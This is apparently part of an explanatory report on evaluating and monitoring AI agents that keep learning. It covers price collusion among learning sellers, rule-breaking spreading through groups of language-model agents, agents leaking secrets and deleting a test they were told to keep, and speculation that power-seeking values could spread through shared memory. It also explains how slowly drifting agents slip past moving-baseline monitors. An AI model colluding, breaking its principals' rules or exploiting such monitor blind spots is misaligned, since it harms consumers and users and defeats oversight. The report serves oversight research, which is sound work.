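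**Adapting partners** show what happens when both sides learn. These tests need more than one run because the outcome can vary. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' *EVOCHAMBER* (2026), identical agents reliably became specialists, but which agent took up which speciality differed from run to run. To estimate policy regret, the tester can restore all participants to their earlier state and repeat the run with one policy changed, such as having the assistant consult Ana before every counter-offer.

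**Trained exploiters** show how much a determined opponent could achieve. Some should pursue their own profit and others a specific harm, such as getting the assistant to reveal the highest rent Ana would pay. The report should state how long they trained, by which methods, and whether the same training finds a weakness that the tester has planted. Without this check, a failure to exploit the agent may only mean that the exploiter was poor. Each saved copy of the agent needs new exploiters, since an old one may fail only because the agent has changed.

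The results might look like this, with made-up figures for how often the assistant reveals Ana's highest acceptable rent.

| Partners | At release | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Adapting | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Trained exploiters | 15% | 16% | 38% |

If tested only with frozen partners, the assistant would seem not to have changed. Within a month, the adapting partners learned to get the figure out of it, and it then partly learned to resist them. But something else it learned between the first and third months made it much easier to exploit. Reporting only the average of all nine results, about 10%, would hide both changes.

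## What have groups of adapting agents been observed to do?

Groups of learning agents have raised prices together, settled on arbitrary habits and copied rule-breaking from one another, mostly in ways that testing a single agent would have missed. The field data come from one market, German petrol stations. Researchers have seen related behaviour in experiments with small groups of language-model agents. Simulations of much simpler learners show most clearly how it can arise.

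### Simulated sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. In each period, the programs simultaneously chose from 15 prices, based only on the previous period's prices. Each program learned from its own profit. Nobody instructed them to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

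The study measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive (Nash) equilibrium of a single period, and $\pi^M$ the profit if the sellers acted as one monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

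Three results suggest that the high prices weren't simply due to poor learning. When each program valued the next period's profit at only 35% of the current one's, the gain fell to 16%, and a gain of about 12% could come from the coarse list of prices alone. Programs with no memory of past prices also stayed close to the competitive level. And when the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Undercutting was therefore unprofitable. Economists call such a system of reward and punishment collusion, and this kind is tacit because it involves no agreement.

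Testing one program against a rival with a fixed price would not have revealed this collusion, because such a rival never punishes a price cut. Testing with new partners would have missed most of it too. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Tests with new partners are useful for checking whether an agent can cooperate, but they can miss cooperation that harms someone else.

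With mid-range settings, the pricing programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues regard the time scale as an open question.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), the first study of a real market, used German petrol prices. Pricing software that learns from sales became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations do not announce when they adopt it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices (the method is explained in Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four markers changed abruptly within four weeks: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, the response to oil prices,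 and the response to local weather. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for encouragement from headquarters. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30% in its notice of a talk by Ershov.

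Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. That resembles the punishment in the simulations, but it doesn't prove that the software learned to collude. Some stations may have used the same supplier, which could coordinate prices by using data from all its customers. The data do not show which stations bought the same product.

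The timing of the rise matters most for testing. According to econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), a blog post about the working paper, the researchers hypothesised that the software took about a year to learn collusive tactics. Clark and Ershov don't mention this delay in their summary, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself.

Suppose margins stay flat for 12 months and then rise by 30%. A six-month trial would show no effect, however many stations it covered. A two-year trial would measure an average rise of 15%, half the eventual rise. A trial with only one station in each market would show no effect, however long it ran.

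Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, mentions evidence that the software makes rents follow market conditions more closely, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 and other models set prices in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents, which wrote plans and observations for their own later use, reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of those instructions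 changed the prices substantially, and the researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about price wars.

The Q-learning programs started with no knowledge of markets, whereas a language model's training data includes text about price wars. This probably explains much of the difference in speed. It also means that a year without trouble from older software is no guide to how long a language model would take to cause any.

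The evidence from real markets is less clear for newer systems. By 2023, tenants had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, alleging that landlords used its rent-recommendation software to coordinate. Those claims concern a shared supplier, not separate agents that learned to cooperate, so they would not settle whether Ana's assistant and the landlord's software could drift into a harmful pattern by themselves.

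### Conventions that no single agent prefers

A group can also acquire a bias that its members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a list. They were rewarded if the names matched and penalised if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of only its own recent meetings and no information that it belonged to a group.

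Each group settled on a single name. Groups chose some names far more often than expected by chance, even when agents with no history showed no preference among the names.

A small model with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Agents choose between names A and B, and half start with each. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches 40% of the time and an agent that said B switches 60% of the time. If $a$ is the share of agents using A, then in a large group it grows each round by

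$$0.6\,a(1-a) - 0.4\,a(1-a) = 0.2\,a(1-a).$$

A's share passes 95% after 14 rounds. A tester who asked each agent for its first choice would find an exactly even split between A and B. The agents treat A and B differently only when they react to a mismatch, and the effect is modest until the group repeats it many times.

Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents, which always used a rival name. Small groups of them could switch the whole population to that name, but the number needed depended on the model and on the convention being replaced. The number also depends on the convention in the small model. Committed users of B must make up more than a third of the group to drive out A completely, but a handful of committed users of A can drive out B. An evaluator who tested only the first case would conclude that the group was hard to manipulate.

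These conventions were harmless names. The experiment shows that interaction can create a collective preference, but not that groups will form dangerous ones.

### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied first single agents and then groups as they learned from feedback that favoured bad behaviour. The weights stayed fixed, and the agents adapted through a record of past choices and rewards in their context.

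In the first experiment, an agent played a role such as a baker who may buy flour only from store A, although store B is cheaper. There were 16 such situations and 64 test prompts, and breaking the rule always earned more. Han and colleagues tested two small open models, each as released and after extra training to follow such rules. The training used either DPO, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, or GRPO. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule, in per cent.

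| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 46.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 29.7 | 28.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 23.4 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 18.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 7.8 | 15.6 | 20.3 |

All six rates rose, so a test in the first round would have understated the later rate for every model. The untrained models became worse as well, so Han and colleagues go too far in saying that the benefits of alignment training "erode rapidly". Llama trained with GRPO was 42 points better than its untrained version in round 1 and 53 points better by round 6. DPO's advantage grew slightly for Qwen and shrank slightly for Llama. Only Qwen's advantage from GRPO clearly faded, from 19 points to 11. The trained models' rates rose mostly in the early rounds and then more slowly, which doesn't look like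 a sudden tipping point. Attack success followed a similar pattern when single agents stored lessons from harmless work.

The rules were also morally neutral by design, so a model that buys cheaper flour against instructions might still refuse to help with a crime, however profitable.

#### Giving up a tool

In a second test, Qwen3-8B could solve maths problems by reasoning alone, at a cost of 1 unit, or by using a tool, at a cost of 3. The agent solved one to four easy problems, then attempted a hard one. Tool use fell from 8% after one easy problem to between 0% and 2% after four. The GRPO version's accuracy on hard problems rose from 83% to 92% after two easy problems, then fell to 54% after four.

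The loss of the tool can explain little of the decline, although Han and colleagues partly attribute the decline to it. Between the second and fourth stages, the GRPO version's tool use fell by 6 percentage points and its accuracy by 38, so even if every lost tool use had turned a right answer into a wrong one, about 32 points must have another cause. The researchers' other explanation, that easy problems encouraged shallow reasoning, has to account for most of the fall. The test was probably small, since every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/24, rounded to the nearest per cent.

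A February 2026 revision of the paper used a different model and 157 hard problems. The agent earned 1.2 for a correct answer and lost 0.7 for using the tool or 0.2 for reasoning alone. It was told to maximise reward, so it should have used the tool only when that raised its chance of being right by more than 42 percentage points. Skipping the tool on an easy problem was therefore correct, and the failure to look for is an agent that keeps skipping it after the problems have become hard.

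### Imitation within a group

In their group experiment, Han and colleagues had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a threshold game. Each agent chose whether to "collude". If at least $t$ of them did, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, those who had colluded lost 20% and the rest kept what they had. After each round, all eight saw every choice and result. They played three rounds in each of seven versions of the game.

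With a threshold of $t=4$, untrained agents chose to collude 76.8% of the time in the first round. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Whether collusion spread in later rounds depended mainly on the threshold. It generally spread with thresholds of two or four, but with six or eight, early failures discouraged agents from colluding, and collusion had often almost disappeared by the third round.

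One success was enough to change a group's behaviour. After a successful first round, agents usually had a more than 75% chance of colluding in the second, and for the GRPO version at $t=4$ the chance was 100%. In one run, five of the eight agents colluded at first, then seven, then all eight. One agent that had at first preferred to play safe later referred in its reasoning to the five that had colluded.

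The payoffs make this change sensible. An agent gains 0.2 from colluding if exactly $t-1$ of the others do, because its choice then decides whether the collusion succeeds. It loses 0.2 if fewer do. If the others choose independently, colluding at $t=4$ raises an agent's expected payoff once each of the others is more than about 47% likely to collude. At $t=6$, the figure is about 72%. Seeing one success can easily raise an agent's estimate of that likelihood above 47%.

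Chance therefore strongly affects whether a group keeps colluding. If eight agents each collude with probability 35.7%, about three groups in ten will reach the threshold of four in the first round. Those groups may then collude every time, while otherwise identical groups stop. Testing one agent, or even one group, could not show this difference between groups.

"Collusion" is a misleading name for the choice. In the paper's sample instructions, an agent decides whether to invest in a shared pool, and a successful investment benefits everyone in the game, including those who kept their money, and harms nobody. The same spread of confidence could help a group maintain a useful practice. The experiment is good evidence that success spreads behaviour through a group of identical models, but it provides little evidence on whether they would copy behaviour they recognised as harmful.

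### Limits that get lost between agents

A group can break a rule without any member learning to break it. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift, where a safety rule stops governing what agents do as they pass work to one another. Suppose a user forbids a team of coding agents to delete tests. One agent summarises the job for another as "clean up irrelevant files", and the second deletes a failing test. Each has followed the instructions it received. A single agent can also lose a rule when a summary omits it, but a group has more places where this can happen. Permission to read files may become permission to edit them, or a secret may enter an internal message.

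The paper mainly argues for a position, which it supports with 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a privacy test for groups of agents. The tasks came from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Sensitive data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering final answers reduced exposure there to 2.9% of runs but did not change exposure in messages between agents. When Li and colleagues also filtered internal messages and shared memory, exposure in those channels fell to 4.6% of runs.

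A tester who read only the final answers would have missed about six in ten of the runs with a leak. The word "drift" could mislead here, because the agents did not get worse with experience and the study compared channels rather than points in time. The filters were also applied to old records, so the figures do not show what the agents would have done if a message had arrived with information missing. An internal exposure does not always reach an outsider, but it still breaks the rule if the agent that saw the data was not supposed to see it.

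How a group divides its work can matter as much as which model it uses. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised agents in seven ways modelled on historical governments. On the same tasks, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 27.2% of the time in an arrangement modelled on Tang China, where a reviewer could send plans back, and 87.7% in one modelled on Edo Japan, where agents worked in parallel. With another model, MiniMax M2.5, the Tang arrangement did best, at 88.2%. The study measured performance, not safety, but it suggests that a group's test results may not hold when its model or organisation changes.

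### Could values spread through shared memory?

The most far-reaching concern rests on argument rather than observation. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers agents that share a memory or receive the same weight updates. Today, one running copy of a model influences others mostly through people. For example, some chatbot personas have reportedly persuaded users to start the same persona in new chats and to post prompts that help others do so. With a shared memory, a copy could influence the others directly. Several Claude Code agents working from one file of notes are an early example of such sharing.

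The essay then uses an argument from Alex Mallen about which values would spread. Most goals give an agent no reason to change what other copies want. But an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that make later copies want the same, so its values might spread more than their initial share would suggest. Mallen adds that most such values are dangerous. The essay also suggests that the effects could build on one another. An agent might pick up a bad goal from its work, turn it into a more general aim by reflecting on it, and then pass it on.

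No experiment in the essay shows this through a shared memory. The closest evidence is of simpler effects. In the investment game, agents copied a rewarded action from a common record, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which malicious instructions passed from agent to agent. An instruction can spread without any agent adopting it as a value, and an agent may stop following it once someone deletes the text.

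How far a note spreads would depend on how often readers copy it. Suppose each copy leads, on average, to 1.2 copies a week later. One note would then become about 13,000 in a year. At 0.8 copies, it would soon disappear. Nobody has measured this rate for values, and it would depend on the filters, on how the software retrieves notes and on how often it discards them. Operators can search for a note if it is stored as readable text. According to the essay, hidden memories would probably be more dangerous because they can't be searched this way, although text files are easier for an agent to copy elsewhere.

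An innocent mistake could spread in the same way, without any agent seeking influence. If Ana's provider pooled its assistants' lessons in a shared store, a badly worded note such as "send short replies without confirmation" could be applied to people who had never said it.

### From small games to deployed groups

Most of these groups were small, with two to eight agents, or up to 200 in the naming game, and they usually ran on copies of one model with a clear numerical reward. Deployed agents come from different developers, serve users with different wishes and join or leave at any time. Some of these differences should make coordination harder. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain fell as the number of sellers rose, and it fell below 60% when one seller entered and left at random. Other differences could make coordination easier, because millions of people use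 assistants that run on the same few models, and those assistants may react to an event in the same way without communicating.

The pricing research offers the only comparison between such a game and a real market. As in the simulations, high margins at German petrol stations depended on competitors' software and came with quick responses to price cuts. But the simulations were a poor guide to timing. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make 7,300 changes in a year, less than 1% of the 850,000 periods that the simulated sellers needed to learn. Commercial software may have learned faster because its developers trained it on past prices and sales, or the rise in margins may have had another cause. Experiments with small groups are therefore more useful for finding out what could go wrong than for predicting when or how often it will.

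Economists could study the petrol stations because German law requires them to disclose their prices, so records existed from before and after the stations adopted the software. Groups of language-model agents leave no comparable public record. Their operators hold the messages and memories that would show whether a group had changed, and outside researchers usually see only what one agent says to one user.

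## How can a change in behaviour be detected while the system is in use?

An operator can score a sample of an agent's interactions each day and watch whether the scores shift. Factories have long used this kind of monitoring to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. It works well when failures are common and somebody soon finds out which outputs were wrong. It is less suited to detecting harmful acts by AI agents, which are usually rare and often unreported.

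### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer

Much of the theory comes from research on concept drift, which concerns programs that make predictions from a stream of data. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a program that picks out relevant property news for a reader looking for a flat. If the news site hires a new editor, the writing style changes, but the program's rule for choosing articles still works because the reader wants the same ones. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the articles may look the same as before, but the rule is now wrong because the ones about holiday homes have become relevant.

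The distribution $p(X)$ describes which inputs $X$ arrive, and $p(y \mid X)$ describes how the correct output $y$ depends on them. Researchers often call a change in $p(X)$ virtual drift and a change in $p(y \mid X)$ real drift, though usage varies. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "permanent drift" among the other names for real drift. An operator can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone. Detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out, because someone has to say what the correct output now is.

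Drift also varies in timing. It is sudden when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental when the old sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while before the new one takes over. Drift can also recur. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud patterns that change around Black Friday each year. A single odd reading is not drift, and a program that adapts to it will perform worse.

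A learning agent's own behaviour may also drift. The same detectors work here because they need only a series of numbers, such as failures per day. But for the same reason, an alarm does not show whether the agent, its users or the world has changed.

### Test first, then train

Prequential evaluation gives a running score for a system that learns as it works. Each new case first tests the system and then trains it. Suppose Ana's assistant is learning which messages she wants to see. When a message arrives, the assistant predicts whether she will open it. It then records what she did, adds any error to its running total, and only after that learns from the case. The assistant is therefore always tested on cases it hasn't yet learned from, and no cases need to be kept out of training for a separate test set.

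An average over the whole history can hide a change in behaviour. If the assistant is right 95% of the time for 1,000 messages and 75% of the time for the next 1,000, its average of 85% describes neither period. Evaluators therefore use only the latest cases or give older ones less weight. If a case's weight falls by 1% with each new case, a case from 100 cases ago has about 37% of the weight of the newest one.

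The method depends on learning the right answer soon after each prediction. Gama and colleagues note that this can take a year in credit scoring, because the lender has to wait to see who goes bankrupt. If the assistant wrongly renews Ana's lease, she may find out only when the contract arrives.

### A drift detector, step by step

The Page-Hinkley test is one of the methods from 1954. It adds up how far each value $x_t$ lies above the average so far, $\bar x_t$, after subtracting a small allowance $\delta$ for changes that do not matter:

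$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar x_t - \delta).$$

While nothing changes, this sum tends to fall because of the allowance. If the values increase, the sum starts to rise. The test statistic is the difference between the sum and its lowest value so far, and the test raises an alarm when this difference exceeds a threshold $\lambda$.

In this made-up example, reviewers check 100 of an agent's actions each day. The true failure rate roughly doubles after day 8, and $\delta$ is 0.5.

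| Day | Failures | Average so far | Sum $m$ | Height above lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.50 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.29 | −2.39 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.25 | −3.14 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.44 | −2.08 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.70 | −0.28 | 2.86 |
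| 11 | 4 | 2.82 | 0.40 | 3.54 |
| 12 | 5 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 5.04 |

With a threshold of 1.5, a single bad day, day 5, sets off a false alarm. With a threshold of 2.5, day 5 raises no alarm and the test detects the real change on day 10. A threshold of 5 would protect against larger flukes, but it delays the alarm until day 12. Every detector has this trade-off between false alarms and delay, and the right setting depends on how much each harms the operator.

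ADWIN, a later method, uses a window of recent values instead of a fixed reference period. It tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the averages of the two differ by more than chance would explain. The window therefore grows while the values are stable and shrinks after a change.

#### What counts as normal?

Both methods update their baseline as new data arrives, which seems sensible for an agent that is supposed to learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* and found that monitors with a fixed baseline raised alarms about legitimate learning, while those with a moving baseline avoided these alarms but missed a hostile agent that changed slowly enough. They conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

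A monitor that compares an agent with its own recent behaviour can miss a rise in failures if the rise is slow enough. Suppose the monitor compares each day's failure rate with the average of the previous 30 days, and raises an alarm only if the rate is at least 0.5 failures per 100 actions higher. If the rate climbs steadily by 0.03 per 100 each day, it is always about 0.47 above the baseline, so apart from chance fluctuations the alarm never sounds. After a year the rate has gone from 2 in 100 to 13 in 100. An operator could run a second monitor that compares the agent with the release version, though somebody would have to investigate its alarms.

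### Why repeated checks need different statistics

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once. Running it on a fresh batch of data every week gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing the same growing dataset repeatedly raises this chance more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but ten evenly spaced tests still raise it to about 19%.

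Repeating a significance test each time a new result arrives can cause many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated this common industry practice on simulated monitoring streams, using a 5% test on a rolling window. In two sets of streams where nothing changed, the practice raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams, respectively.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value:

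$$P(\theta_t \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 0.95.$$

The tester can look after every interaction, stop whenever the result seems clear, or carry on for longer than planned.

The price is wider intervals. A simple formula from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, when adapted to scores between 0 and 1, gives

$$\bar x_t \pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(10.4/0.05)}{t}}.$$

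After 10,000 checks, the margin is ±2.1 percentage points, compared with at most ±1.0 for an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues also give a method with narrower intervals, which stay within twice the ordinary width over a very wide range of sample sizes.

#### Betting against "no change"

Many of these methods rest on an imaginary bet. Suppose an agent's failure rate was 2% at release and the operator worries that it has risen to 4%. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes it on each checked action. A failure doubles the money, and a success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, which is a loss of about 2%. If the rate is still 2%, the bet is fair, because the gambler's average result is

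$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1.$$

A gambler playing a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An operator who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the failure rate really is 4%, the gambler reaches $20 after about 400 checks on average. To build a confidence sequence, a statistician runs one such bet against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached $20. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the general construction.

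Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences remain valid even when the true value changes, but their intervals then cover its average to date. If an agent fails 1% of the time for eleven months and 3% in the twelfth, the average is 1.17%. An interval around 1.17% would be correct but would barely reflect the recent tripling. A confidence sequence is good for checking a claim about the whole period since release. To track the current rate, the operator has to restart it from time to time or add a drift detector.

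### The difficulty with rare harms

Now suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 interactions, and the operator wants to know if that rate has doubled. For a single test with 5% false alarms and 90% power (the chance of noticing a real doubling), the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{p_0} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

where $p_0$ is the old rate and $p_1$ the new one. This gives about 120,000 interactions. Since failures come in whole numbers, the practical answer is about 125,000. The operator would expect 12.5 failures at the old rate and 25 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 19.

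That assumes the operator knows the old rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a sample as large as the new one, each sample needs about 260,000 interactions. A betting test designed to detect exactly this doubling would need about 85,000 checks on average, but far more in unlucky runs.

The test needs 125,000 checked interactions, which would take one reviewer a full working year at one a minute. An agent with a million interactions a day produces that many in three hours, but if the operator checks only 1% of them, the test takes 12.5 days. If the failure rate has doubled, the agent causes 100 extra failures on each of those days.

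Having a model do 125,000 checks would cost only about $195 at the prices Li paid for a strong scoring model. But if the model wrongly flags 1 harmless interaction in 1,000, false flags outnumber real ones by ten to one, and a doubling of real failures raises the total number of flags by only 9%. Detecting an increase that small takes nearly a million interactions. It would be better for people to review the flagged cases, about 140 in the original sample, and count only the real failures.

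General-purpose detectors do badly here. ADWIN would need over a billion interactions in each part of its window to detect this doubling, according to the formula that Gama and colleagues give. The formula assumes only that the values lie in a known range, so it doesn't account for failures being rare.

### A few drifting assistants among many

If each user's assistant learns separately, each one may need its own test. At 20 tasks a day, Ana's assistant would take 17 years to produce 125,000 interactions.

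Pooling users' data solves the shortage but can hide drift in a small share of assistants. Suppose assistants normally fail 1 time in 10,000, and 1% of them drift until they fail 20 times as often. The overall failure rate rises by only 19%, which takes about 2.6 million checks to detect, while each user of a drifted assistant has a failure about every 25 days.

Li's experiments show the same dilution on a smaller scale. When answer quality fell in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the strong scoring model checked 30% of the answers. A monitor with a separate test for each topic detected it at the same sampling rates.

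More tests create more chances of a false alarm, so each test has to meet a stricter standard. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with 10,000 users, each user's gambler would have to reach $200,000 instead of $20. That takes about four times as many checks per user, because the gambler's money grows exponentially. Grouping assistants by what they have learned might be a sensible compromise. For example, an operator could run a single test on all the assistants whose memory contains permission to send messages without asking, though users may object to having their memories searched.

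### When outputs shape the evidence

Ana's assistant might start hiding the messages it expects her to ignore. She can't open messages she never sees, so its predictions about them will all count as correct. If 6 of 60 hidden messages mattered to her, the true error rate is 10% but the measured rate is zero.

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a lender charges borrowers more when it expects more of them to default, and the higher payments push some into default. Say the share that defaults is 5% plus half the share the lender predicted. If the lender predicts 5%, then 7.5% default. If it retrains its model on this result and predicts 7.5%, then 8.75% default. With repeated retraining, both figures approach 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

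A drift detector would raise alarms while the default rate was rising, although the borrowers' own circumstances hadn't changed. The alarms would stop once the rate reached 10%, because the model's predictions would then be accurate, even though they would be causing half of the defaults. Accuracy on current data therefore can't show whether a system is making things worse.

Old records are also of limited help. Gama and colleagues warn that when a system's behaviour affects the data it receives, replaying past data cannot give a fair comparison of methods. For example, Ana's mail from March records how people reacted to the assistant she had then, which may not show how they would react to the one she has now.

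One remedy is to act against the prediction occasionally. If the assistant showed Ana a random 5% of the messages it would otherwise hide, her reactions would give an unbiased estimate of its error. This is acceptable for newsletters, but an operator could hardly let an agent carry out a random 5% of the payments it flags as fraudulent. For dangerous actions, operators have to check the predictions in a simulation or through human review.

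### Fixed probe questions

Operators can ask an agent the same questions at regular intervals, each time using a disposable copy of its current state. Since the questions stay the same, a change in the results must come from the agent or the scoring method.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a betting test that needs only the ability to send prompts. The original and current versions of a model answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained on earlier scores, bets on how the two versions' next scores will differ. The operator can set a tolerance so that trivial changes do not trigger an alarm.

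The researchers trained three small open models further to remove their safety training, saved ten altered versions of each along the way, and scored the answers for toxicity. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more, and a few hundred were often enough. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

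These models had changed a great deal because someone had deliberately made them toxic. The test would detect a narrow change, such as a willingness to send short replies without anyone seeing them first, only if the probes happened to cover it. The test also requires access to the original version, or at least to its saved answers, which an outside auditor may not have.

Probes can make rare failures easier to study. If an agent fails a set of difficult probes 20% of the time, about 40 of them are enough to detect a doubling of that rate, compared with 125,000 ordinary interactions. But the failure rate on probes may double while the rate in real use hardly changes. OpenAI's hard test cases were a poor guide to real rates for the same reason. A learning agent might also recognise probes that never change.

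### Scored transcripts, and scorers that change

Sampling real transcripts avoids artificial questions and captures changes in what users ask, but a person or a model has to score the transcripts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a model's scores for many answers with people's labels for a few. In one test, a small question-answering model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, some 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit. An older method raised it at about step 530.

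The scoring model can also change, because it is usually a commercial product whose maker may update it without notice. An operator who sees scores fall can't tell whether the agent got worse or the scoring got stricter. A wrong guess could lead the operator to withdraw a product that still works well or ignore a real decline.

Li's solution is to have the current scoring model re-rate, at regular intervals, a set of 200 old answers with fixed human ratings. The agent can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the scoring model has changed. The method attributes an alarm on these answers to the scoring model, unless the agent's own scores set off an alarm more than a set number of items earlier.

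Li tested this on two public collections of rated texts, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. In one test, the scoring model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by between 0.02 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected this change in all the streams of chatbot answers and 83% of the streams of summaries, and typically needed about 500 items to do so. The Page-Hinkley test, tuned to avoid false alarms, detected it in 8% of the streams of chatbot answers and 40% of the streams of summaries.

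A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it lowers scores just as a worse product does. With the widest time allowance, Li's method correctly attributed the change to the scorer in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in every stream of summaries. However, the method requires enough fixed answers, scored often enough. With 50 fixed answers scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the scorer to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

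The method was worse at detecting real declines in the product. It missed 17 of 60 in the chatbot answers, but only 2 of 60 in the summaries. A scorer that becomes more lenient can also hide a decline. A rise of 0.07 in its scores could cancel out a decline of the same size, and a monitor that checks only for falling scores would miss it.

Richter and colleagues' test largely avoids the problem because the same scorer rates the old and new versions side by side. If the scorer becomes stricter, both versions lose marks. An operator who keeps old transcripts can get some of the same protection by rescoring them with the new ones.

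### Persona monitors

Some monitors check whether an agent is departing from its intended manner. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for this in its internal activity. Most customers lack that access, so they need a black-box monitor, which uses only the model's input and output text.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents such as Claude Code. It compares each message from the user with about 60 short sentences that describe good and bad working habits, such as checking a live website after an update or assuming that the update worked. If the message is closer in meaning to the bad habits than to the good ones, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's context.

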